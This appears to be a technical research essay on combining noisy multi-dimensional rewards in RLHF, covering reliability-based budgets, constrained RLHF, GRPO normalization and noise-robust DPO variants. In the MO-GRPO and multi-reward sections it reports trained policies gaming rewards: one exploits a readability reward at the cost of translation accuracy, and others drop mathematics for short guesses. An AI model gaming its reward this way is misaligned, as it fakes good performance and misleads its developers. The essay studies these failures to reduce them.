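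A dimension's weight also no longer controls how strongly training optimizes it. If scores are normally distributed, 2 nats of optimization on helpfulness alone raises average helpfulness by 2 standard deviations and average correctness by 1.8, even though correctness has zero weight. If correctness had the unreliable labels, only a negative weight would limit that increase.

Subtracting from each correctness score whatever the helpfulness score predicts, to remove the overlap, would leave little of value. If both scores have a reliability of 0.92 and their errors are independent, the remainder has a reliability of about 0.24, because the subtraction removes most of the signal and adds the second score's noise to the first's. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) takes a milder approach to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response.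 It prunes redundant criteria and chooses weights that stop highly correlated ones from counting too often.

I think it is better to limit how far a dimension's score moves than to limit its weight. If the score is normally distributed, a budget of b nats corresponds to a ceiling of σ√(2b) on the rise in its average, whatever caused the rise. The ceiling means the same thing whether or not the dimensions are correlated, and a developer can check it during training by scoring a sample of responses.

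### Equal weights on standardized rewards

Many developers rescale every reward to a standard deviation of 1 and add them up. When the rewards are uncorrelated, this applies 1/(2β²) nats of optimization pressure to each dimension, regardless of how reliable its labels are.

Rescaling does solve one problem, which is that training can neglect rewards with low variance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, draws several responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly training promotes or discourages that response. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO on a plain sum of rewards tends to optimize those with high variance and ignore the rest, as expected from the w²σ² terms. In a translation task, the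 policy gamed a readability reward and neglected the accuracy of the translation. Standardizing each reward separately within the group fixed this.

But standardization doesn't distinguish noise from real differences between responses. When every response in a group is about equally coherent, most of the variation in the coherence scores is error, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. Such groups are probably common for coherence in HelpSteer2, because few of its responses were incoherent.

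### Shrinking each score by its reliability

The most direct design multiplies each score's distance from the average by the score's reliability, then adds up the dimensions. Psychometricians have long used this rule, known as Kelley's formula, to estimate a person's true score from one test result. With HelpSteer2's final kappas, a rating 2 points above average would count as 1.59 points for correctness and 0.86 for coherence.

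Shrinkage alone makes the budget proportional to reliability. Multiplying a proxy by its reliability ρ reduces its variance from σ²/ρ to ρσ², where σ² is the true variance. The dimension's share of the divergence is then ρσ²/(2β²), which is the best budget under Gaussian noise.

A trained reward model already partly shrinks its outputs when labels are noisy, which makes it easy to choose the wrong scaling factor. A model trained on scores predicts something close to the overall mean when it can't tell responses apart, so multiplying its output by the raters' reliability would penalize the same noise twice. Models trained on comparisons behave similarly. If raters flip a share e of the labels, the fitted score gap for a clear-cut pair levels off at log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.66 for a noise rate of 16% and 1.10 for 25%. An unweighted sum of such rewards therefore already puts less optimization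 pressure on the noisier dimension, and standardizing the rewards undoes this.

A developer could estimate the shrinkage factor by collecting fresh human ratings and regressing them on the reward model's scores. The slope is the factor to use, and a slope of 1 means no shrinkage is needed. Rater noise makes the slope estimate less precise but does not bias it. A search found no experiment that trains a language model on scores shrunk by rater reliability, so the evidence for this design is entirely theoretical.

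### Holding each reward at its threshold

Constrained RLHF replaces reward weights with target values. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was METEOR, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the line a human had written. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The true reward averaged other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

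To find the thresholds, the team first trained policies on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty, and tracked the true reward, which rose and then fell in both cases. They called the value of each trained reward at this peak its proxy point. The team then fitted a surface that predicted the true reward from both scores. The surface's highest point differed from the two separate peaks, and policies trained toward the joint thresholds did better than policies trained toward the separate ones. The point at which a reward stops helping therefore depends on which other rewards rise with it, and a budget computed from one dimension's labels can't reflect that.

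The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while each reward sits exactly at its threshold. It maximizes

−KL + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

where v is the policy's average score on a reward, θ the threshold and μ a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as an adjustable weight. Whenever a score is below its threshold, the algorithm raises the multiplier, and whenever it is above, the algorithm lowers it, if necessary below zero. A negative multiplier pushes the score back down. This is what the correlated case calls for, because it can restrain a dimension that rises only because another one does.

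Moskovitz and colleagues also tried treating the thresholds as minimums. The policy then drifted past the intent threshold, and its final true reward was slightly lower. A third version, the closest of the three to a budget, maximized the weighted rewards and used the thresholds as ceilings. It did noticeably worse than the others, which the team attributes to unstable optimization. A reliability budget built as a hard cap may have the same problem.

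Setting the thresholds 10% too low or too high reduced the final true reward. Finding them took ten training runs, the same number ordinary training got to tune its fixed weights. A variant that used less compute adjusted the thresholds during a single run of double length. It came close to the same result but sometimes settled on a second-best pair. Both searches require measuring the true reward repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied this approach to one learned reward model and needed a gold reward model to find the threshold. A budget based on agreement would avoid these measurements.

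The experiment is awkward for the proposal in one respect, because both rewards were perfectly reliable in the sense used for raters, yet the true reward still peaked and then fell on both. Software computed the two rewards, so scoring the same line again always gives the same number.

### When reliable rewards crowd each other out

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining rewards on mathematics problems, with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One reward was for a correct final answer. The other was either for a response under 200 tokens or for a negative final answer, which was a deliberately useless signal. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct.

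| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Each reward standardized | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
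| Brevity or sign counts only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

In most of these runs, the policy stopped doing mathematics. With the brevity reward, it often answered in nine tokens, which is enough for a bare guess. Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified model with two yes-or-no rewards, that any rule that treats the two alike makes the policy end up favoring the one easier to earn, even if the policy started out favoring the other.

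Both rewards were again perfectly reliable, so a budget based on reliability alone would have allowed equal optimization of each. The Lagrange row is weaker evidence against constrained RLHF than it looks, because Li and colleagues adapted the method to GRPO and a single combined reward. Even so, the multipliers that worked with GPT-2 offer no general protection.

The row with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 shows a problem with every design that works through weights. If none of eight attempts at a hard problem is correct and only one is short, a brevity weight of w gives the short attempt a reward of w and the rest zero. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so w cancels, and the short attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. The relation between weight and divergence holds for training with a fixed β, but GRPO's rescaling breaks it, so a reliability factor has to come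 after the rescaling.

The last row is the remedy Li and colleagues propose. A wrong answer scores 0, a correct answer scores 0.5, and a correct answer that also earns the second reward scores 1. They decide which reward takes priority by training briefly on each one alone, measuring the KL divergence per token from the starting model, and choosing the reward that moved the policy least. On mathematics, the second reward moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. These trial runs come closest to directly measuring KL divergence by dimension. They would also be useful alongside agreement because they indicate how easily a policy can game a reward, though Li and colleagues caution that low drift does not guarantee that a reward is trustworthy.

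### Rewards that level off

A developer can also build the limit into the reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if raters would prefer it to a reference response, and train the policy to imitate the reference policy's good responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this amounts to replacing the reward r with

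u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of the reference response. Well below r_ref, each extra point of r still earns about one point of u. Above it the gains quickly fade. Suppose one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward makes the second response ten times more likely relative to the first than it was before training. The transformed reward makes it 1.01 times more likely. A learned reward model can hardly tell two such responses apart, so the raw reward makes a huge change to the policy on the basis of noise.

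Adding up transformed rewards also gives the log probability that a response is good on every dimension, if the judgments on different dimensions are independent given the response. Suppose one response beats its references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the transformed sum gives the balanced response about 1.8 times the other's probability of being good on both.

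The team tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference value r_ref was the 85th percentile of the reference policy's own rewards on each prompt, and for harmlessness it was the reward of a canned refusal. Two separate judges preferred policies trained on the transformed reward to those trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence. The policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on shortcuts, such as turning every answer into a list or telling the user to consult a professional. Without the reference value, the logarithmic transform did worse than the raw reward.

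The reference value acts as a weight here. Lowering it for one dimension makes that dimension level off sooner, which leaves more of the optimization to the others. A reliability budget could therefore set a lower r_ref for dimensions where raters agree less. If rewards are normally distributed, the 85th percentile lies 1.04 standard deviations above average, and raising the average that far takes about 0.54 nats of KL divergence. The limit is soft because u never becomes completely flat and optimizing a correlated reward can still raise the score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues report that they needed a smaller KL penalty to reach the same divergence as with raw rewards, since a reward that has leveled off no longer pushes the model to diverge further.

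### Weighting comparisons

Everything so far treats all labels on a dimension as equally reliable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labeled comparisons without a separate reward model, ordinarily counts a 3–2 vote among raters the same as a 5–0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds on DPO and weights each comparison by how far its raters agreed.

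Their method has two parts. The first estimates how often each rater confuses one answer with another, and uses those error rates to infer the true preference in every comparison. It alternates between the two estimates until they settle, and drops comparisons that it infers to be ties. The second part computes the share p of the remaining votes, weighted by rater reliability, that favor one response, and a consistency score

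s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score s is 1 minus the entropy of the vote in bits. For equally reliable raters, it is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.28 for 4–1, 0.03 for 3–2 and 0 for an even split. The weight on the comparison is (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2. With λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, less than twice the 0.50 given to an evenly split one.

The table gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. Win rates on the first benchmark are adjusted for response length.

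| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Consistency weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from better labels, and weighting added about a point. Weighting without the better labels gave no improvement. Using s itself as the weight, which would give a 3–2 vote almost no influence, scored 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, no better than plain DPO. Huang and colleagues think such small weights made training too weak. Of the available experiments, this one comes closest to testing the proposal's basic idea, because it reduces pressure where real people disagree, and the benefit was small.

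Part of the reason may be that weighting a comparison doesn't limit how far it can push the policy. The weight only multiplies the loss, which keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses. Unless other comparisons pull the other way, halving the weight slows this widening but doesn't make it stop any sooner.

### Weighting responses

GRPO raises a problem that DPO doesn't, because each response's advantage depends on the rest of its group. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of eight in which seven responses earn 0 and one earns a high reward that is almost certainly false. Scaling that response's advantage by a reliability of 0.01 after the usual calculation reduces it to nearly zero, but the false reward has already raised the group average, so each of the others still gets an undeserved advantage of −0.38.

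Using the reliabilities as weights in the group average helps, but low reliability shared by the whole group has no effect, because the weights are divided by their total so that they sum to one. If every response in the group has a reliability of 0.2, the weights are the same as if every response had a reliability of 1, and training proceeds at full strength on unreliable scores.

STAR-GRPO therefore weights each response by its reliability when it estimates the center of the group, using a method that limits the influence of outliers. It then multiplies the advantages by the group's average reliability. In the example, the suspicious response's advantage is at most 0.01, and each of the other responses has an advantage of at most 0.0014. If total reliability is too low, the algorithm skips the group.

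The reliability of a response is calculated from the gap between two automated scores, without human raters. In a test on medical questions, one language model graded each response against a rubric and another graded it without the rubric. Reliability began to fall once the rubric score exceeded the other score by about 0.16, and was 0.18 at a gap of 0.25. A third model, not used in training, gave the final STAR-GRPO policy 0.317 and the ordinary GRPO policy 0.271, although the STAR-GRPO policy had a slightly lower rubric score (0.549 against 0.564).

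Tian and colleagues also prove that no test based on the difference between the two scores can detect an error that shifts both by the same amount. This is another form of the shared-error problem.

The second multiplication is the useful one for a budget by dimension. Low agreement on coherence affects every response in the group, so it has to enter as an absolute factor on the coherence advantage after normalization, or it will cancel out.

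### Weighting rubric criteria

Item response theory is the branch of testing theory that separates the ability of a student from the properties of the exam questions. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics, with responses as the students and criteria as the questions. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and a response of quality z satisfies it with probability

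P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When a is large, the criterion separates good responses from bad ones sharply. When a is near zero, the verdict is close to a coin toss that says little about quality. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on a response, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

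Because of the prior, this method is the one most similar to shrinking by reliability. A few weak criteria barely move the estimate away from zero. With a prior variance of 1, a single criterion of average difficulty and a = 1 gives an estimate with a reliability of about 0.39, and ten such criteria give about 0.86. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the same increase from one rater to ten. Ordinary GRPO would again cancel any shrinkage shared by the whole group.

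Policies trained this way satisfied an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria across four datasets than policies trained on a weighted sum of verdicts, and up to 5.6 points more of the hardest criteria. Each condition had one training run. Discrimination, the parameter that resembles reliability, seems to contribute little to these gains. When Yazdani and colleagues used the model to predict a missing verdict, its accuracy was 79.5 on a scale where 50 is chance, and fixing discrimination at a = 1 for every criterion lowered it only to 79.4.

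Discrimination also differs somewhat from reliability. The model assumes that all criteria reflect one underlying quality, so a criterion that judges apply consistently but that is unrelated to the others will get a low a. A safety criterion in a rubric about medical knowledge could lose its influence this way. That may be acceptable within one dimension, but it would be a mistake across several.

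### Where the reliability figures come from

| Design | What it restrains | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | A dimension | Rater agreement or a calibration slope (untested) |
| Constrained RLHF | A dimension | Peaks in a held-out true reward |
| Credit only if correct | Every dimension but one | KL divergence in trial runs |
| Leveling-off rewards | Each response's reward on a dimension | Scores of reference responses |
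| Consistency-weighted DPO | A comparison | Human votes on helpfulness |
| STAR-GRPO | A response and its group | Gap between two automated scores |
| Item response theory | A rubric criterion | A language model's verdicts |

Only the weighted version of DPO uses measured human disagreement, and it does so for a single dimension. A search for rewards weighted by human agreement on each dimension found none. Some methods adjust the weights of dimensions during training, but for other reasons. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes one that favors criteria on which the current responses differ, and another that favors dimensions with a large shortfall, stalled progress or volatile scores. Noise increases both the differences between scores and their volatility, so these methods could give the most weight to the least reliable dimensions.

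Cost may explain part of the gap. A rubric can have different criteria for every prompt, and paying several people to rate them all would be too expensive. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) groups such criteria into a few dimensions for each subject area. Chat has five, including factual reliability and communication style, which is few enough to make measuring agreement between raters affordable.

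### Whether reward heads measure what their names say

A limit on coherence is useful only if the coherence reward measures coherence. Reward scores can also track length, for example in ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM has 19 outputs, or heads, with names such as honesty, safety and verbosity, and a second network that weights them differently for each prompt. The team found that most of the heads were highly correlated with verbosity. To stop the final score from favoring long answers, they subtracted from each head just enough of the verbosity score to make the correlation zero. The correction works on average over one reference dataset, but a policy in training may produce responses outside that dataset's range.

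The published evaluation covers the combined score, not the separate heads. An informal audit of the heads suggests that their accuracy depends heavily on the test. On ordinary preference pairs, the helpfulness head chose the preferred response less than half the time. On HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in one dimension, it was right 67% of the time, but the safety head was right on 71% of the same pairs. The verbosity head was right on 95% of pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, and the correctness head was right on 65% of pairs that differed mainly in correctness. Raters agree far more about correctness than about verbosity, so a budget set by rater agreement would have given the correctness head the larger allowance even though it was the less accurate of the two.

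## The case for correcting the labels or the loss instead

A reliability budget limits how far training optimizes a noisy reward but doesn't correct the reward itself. The alternative is to correct it before optimization starts. If raters flip labels at random and at a known rate, the distortion follows an exact formula, which a developer can invert. The corrected reward would then need no special limit, however often the raters disagreed.

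### What flips do to a Bradley–Terry model

Let p be the probability that an error-free judgment favors response A over response B, and suppose raters flip a share e of their labels. A recorded label favors A either when the true judgment was A and the rater recorded it correctly, or when the true judgment was B and the rater flipped it. The probability of a label for A is therefore

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

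which always lies between e and 1 − e. The reward model fits this distorted probability, which is why the gap it learns between two responses has a cap of log((1 − e)/e). When two responses are nearly equal, the learned gap is the true gap times 1 − 2e, a factor of 0.68 at InstructGPT's implied flip rate of 16%.

| True gap | True preference | Learned gap, 16% flips | Learned gap, 25% flips | Learned gap, 40% flips |
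|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.66 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

This shrinkage already acts like a budget. At a fixed β, the divergence that a reward causes is roughly proportional to the reward's variance, so when most reward gaps are small, flipping labels at a rate e multiplies the divergence by about (1 − 2e)². That leaves 46% of the divergence at a flip rate of 16%, 25% at a rate of 25% and 4% at a rate of 40%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect in a small model trained with DPO to write positive movie reviews. With the same β and one pass through the data, the policy moved away from the reference policy more slowly when 10% or 30% of the labels were flipped.

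Flips also preserve the order of the responses, because a larger true gap always produces a larger learned gap. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward ranks all responses in the true order, the policy that maximizes it under a KL penalty earns more true reward than the reference policy, whatever the size of β. Calculus gives a stronger result. As β falls, the average true reward changes at a rate proportional to the covariance between the learned and true rewards under the current policy, and two rewards that rank responses identically can't have a negative covariance. So with enough data, random flips never make the true reward fall as β decreases.

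The condition "with enough data" matters because most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large model trained for long enough can memorize every label, including the wrong ones. Its learned gaps can then grow past the cap, and the order is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

### How normalization removes the shrinkage

Noisy labels shrink reward scores, which weakens optimization pressure, but many training methods undo this protection by rescaling rewards. Suppose four responses to a prompt have clean coherence scores of −1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO gives the best response an advantage of 1.41. If raters flip 25% of the labels, the scores shrink to about −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The standard deviation that GRPO divides by shrinks by the same factor, so the advantage is still 1.41 and GRPO optimizes for coherence as strongly as it would with clean labels.

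With several dimensions, it matters whether the developer adds up the rewards before or after rescaling them. If correctness has a flip rate of 16% and coherence one of 25%, their scores shrink to 0.68 and 0.50 times their original size. Adding the scores first and rescaling the total preserves that ratio, so coherence still counts for less. Standardizing each dimension separately, as MO-GRPO does, gives the two equal weight again.

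Normalization does further harm when data are limited. A reward model contains both signal and estimation error, and flips shrink only the signal, because the labels on a close pair vary about as much with flips as without them. Suppose the clean signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the error 0.5, so signal makes up 80% of the reward's variance. A flip rate of 25% halves the signal and leaves the error unchanged. The raw reward then causes 40% of the divergence that clean labels would have caused, and half of its variance is error. Standardizing brings the divergence back to 100% without reducing the error's share of the variance.

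### Losses that use the flip rate

The simplest change to the loss is label smoothing. Conservative DPO (cDPO), a variant from DPO's own inventors, treats each label as probably right:

(1 − e) · L(chosen over rejected) + e · L(rejected over chosen)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. For a single label this loss is smallest at a gap of log((1 − e)/e), so even a model that has memorized the data has no reason to go further. But on labels that raters have already flipped at rate e, smoothing has the same effect as flipping them a second time. The effective flip rate becomes 2e(1 − e), which turns 16% into 27% and lowers the cap from 1.66 to 1.00. Smoothing therefore doesn't correct the shrinkage. It adds to it.

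cDPO applies less optimization pressure where labels are noisier, so it is a rough test of the budget idea, and the results are poor. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labeled comparisons, after flipping 40% of the labels. The model trained with plain DPO won 83% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while the one trained with cDPO won 59%. In most other published comparisons, cDPO performs the same as plain DPO or slightly worse.

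Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, go the other way and remove the bias. Their loss, rDPO, is

[(1 − e) · L(chosen over rejected) − e · L(rejected over chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

A label is correct with probability 1 − e and flipped with probability e. Averaging the formula over both cases cancels the terms for the wrong order and multiplies the loss for the right order by (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. Dividing by 1 − 2e then gives the loss that clean labels would have given.

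Correcting the loss requires more data. rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to reach a given accuracy: 2.2 times at a flip rate of 16%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. In the example above, correcting for 25% flips restores the signal to a standard deviation of 1 but also doubles the error to 1. The corrected reward then causes 1.6 times the divergence of a clean one, and half of its variance is error. Returning to the clean case would take four times as many labels. A developer who corrects the loss without collecting more labels therefore pushes harder on the noisy dimension than on a clean one, whereas a budget would reduce the pressure on the noisy dimension.

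The rDPO loss equals the DPO loss minus e/(1 − 2e) times the reward gap, where e is the flip rate, so it adds a constant incentive to widen the gap. Plain DPO's incentive fades as the gap grows, but rDPO's never falls below e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.24 at a flip rate of 16%. Similar pairs with flipped labels have to offset this incentive, and a model that memorizes individual pairs can avoid that offset.

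Even so, rDPO did well in its first test. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 10,000 pairs of movie reviews, flipped 40% of the labels and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After 1,000 training steps, the average true reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for cDPO; DPO with clean labels also reached 0.99. When they used the same losses to train a reward model and optimized a policy against it, the unbiased loss scored 0.94 and the ordinary loss 0.78. Smoothing scored 0.87, making this one of the few cases in which it helped.

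The method also requires a value for e, and agreement may be a poor way to estimate it. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where agreement implies a flip rate of about 25%, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% and got the best results with 10%. One likely reason is that some disagreement comes from close pairs, which need no correction. If a developer mistakes genuine disagreement over a pair with a true gap of 1.65 for a 16% flip rate, the correction will inflate that gap to more than 6.

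The newest proposal tolerates a wrong guess in some circumstances. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, a paper from July, start from the formula for the distorted probability and solve it for the true gap. If the learned gap is s and a = e/(1 − e), then

true gap = log[(e^s − a) / (1 − a · e^s)]

(Here e^s is the exponential function.) Applying this after training would require the original pairs, so they build it into the loss:

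−log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)]

where Δ is the gap that the model assigns in favor of the chosen response. Apart from a constant, this is the negative log probability of the recorded label, given that raters flip a share e. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss two years earlier and set it aside, because its average differs from that of the clean loss. Its minimum is nevertheless in the right place.

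Unlike rDPO, this loss gives little weight to labels that look wrong. Its gradient is largest when Δ is (log a)/2, or −0.69 for an assumed flip rate of 20%, and approaches zero when the model strongly favors the response the label rejects. Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that assuming too high a flip rate does no harm, but the proof requires that error-free raters would always agree. If they would sometimes disagree, an assumed rate of 40% turns any response that wins more than 60% of the labels into a certain winner.

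### Losses that do not need the flip rate

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same constant K for every gap z. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). If raters flip a share e of the labels, the average loss on a pair becomes

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

Label flips rescale the loss and add a constant, which doesn't move its minimum, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate e as long as it is below one half. But the loss discards the size of preferences. Its best solution assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to every comparison, so a response that 51% of raters prefer looks as superior as one that 99% prefer. A developer can't use such a reward to decide how hard to optimize, because it doesn't show how much each improvement is worth.

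ROPO combines the two. Its loss is a weighted sum of the DPO loss and the sigmoid loss, and the sigmoid loss gets 14 times the weight in the main experiments. As a result, the model largely ignores labels it strongly disagrees with but retains some sense of degree. Liang and colleagues then discard the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In a test with summaries, 60% of the discarded pairs had flipped labels, compared with 34% when they used the DPO loss to pick pairs. They also generate new responses to the discarded prompts, pair them with the original responses and label the originals as better.

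On the UltraFeedback data with 40% of the labels flipped, plain DPO won 82.7% of comparisons. Changing the loss raised this to 86.3%, discarding pairs then raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it to 87.7%. At this noise level, the loss contributed about twice as much as the filtering, though Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

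Some raters are more careful than others, and a single flip rate wastes that information. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability η for each rater, meaning the share of that rater's labels that are correct. If the model in training gives a label a probability p of matching the true preference, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks a response to which the model assigns a 20% chance of being better. Then w is 0.69, and training still mostly follows the rater's label. If the model assigns only a 5% chance, w falls to 0.32 and training pushes toward the opposite label. The rater's new reliability is the average w over all of that rater's labels, and training alternates between updating the two estimates. The method that Huang and colleagues combined with consistency weights also infers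 rater errors, but from several votes on the same pair. RE-PO can work with one vote per pair because it compares that vote with the model's own prediction.

On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. The largest reported gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came from an UltraFeedback-based dataset without rater identities, where Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one rater. The size of that gain depended on starting η at 0.9, since starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave a win rate of only about 31%.

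It is unclear whether RE-PO's gains come from removing random errors. Judging by its name, the dataset for the main Llama experiment was labeled with ArmoRM, which gives a pair the same scores every time. Such labels contain no random flips, yet RE-PO still improved on plain DPO by about three points. It may be removing ArmoRM's systematic mistakes, or discounting surprising labels may help for reasons unrelated to noise.

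Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's own probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could be confident in the wrong labels. This is also a risk when most raters share an error. If the model has learned the error from them, a rater who labels those pairs correctly will look unreliable.

### What injected noise costs

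Researchers usually measure the effect of flipped labels by adding them on purpose. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) used an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of summaries and dialogue responses, corrupted the labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter policy on them with DPO. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the policy's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model at a noise rate of 45%, and lost to it only when the labels were completely random.

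The theory of label flips predicts this shape. Recovering the same information takes six times as many labels at 30% noise as at 0%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. As noise rises, a dataset of fixed size therefore remains sufficient over a wide range and then quickly becomes too small.

Gao and colleagues also tried restraining optimization by raising β, but this generally did not reduce the damage and sometimes made the results worse. Like cDPO's record, this result counts against the proposal. However, a budget can help only if training would otherwise go past the peak, and nothing in the experiment indicates that it did.

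Nishimori and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs for one epoch with β = 0.1, and had GPT-4o-mini compare its responses with reference responses. They gave rDPO the true rate of injected flips, and used ROPO's loss without its filtering or new pairs. The table gives win rates averaged over ten random seeds.

| Dataset and injected flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO loss | Ramp (symmetric) | Sigmoid (symmetric) |
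|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 0% | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Anthropic, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Anthropic, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Anthropic, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
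| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

Plain DPO lost only about five points on either dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, and the best alternative recovered about half of that loss on the Anthropic data. If raters had already mislabeled 25% of the Anthropic data, flipping 40% of the labels at random makes 45% of them wrong, and one would expect performance to collapse at that level. Either the original labels are more accurate than rater agreement suggests, or the test is insensitive. The second explanation is quite plausible, because training began from a model already tuned to follow instructions, which may have beaten most of the reference responses from the start.

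With a Llama model of the same size, Wang, Liu and colleagues got a drop three times as large. They measured win rates against the model before preference training, with GPT-5 as the judge and each method at its best settings. On Anthropic's data, plain DPO fell from 85.4% to 69.8% as injected flips rose from 0% to 40%, while rDPO fell from 88.0% to 84.4% and their own loss from 90.8% to 85.6%. On summaries, DPO fell from 72.2% to 56.1%. Depending on the setup, both the harm from a given flip rate and the benefit of rDPO can range from almost none to large.

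Their reward-model experiment is easier to interpret. They drew 20 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest reward, which gives a divergence of about 2 nats whichever loss trained the reward model. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so shrinkage can't affect it. With 40% of the labels flipped, the win rate on summaries still fell from 79.4% to 69.1% for the ordinary reward model and from 82.8% to 77.5% for the one trained with the new loss. The noise must have damaged the ranking itself, as one would expect with limited data.

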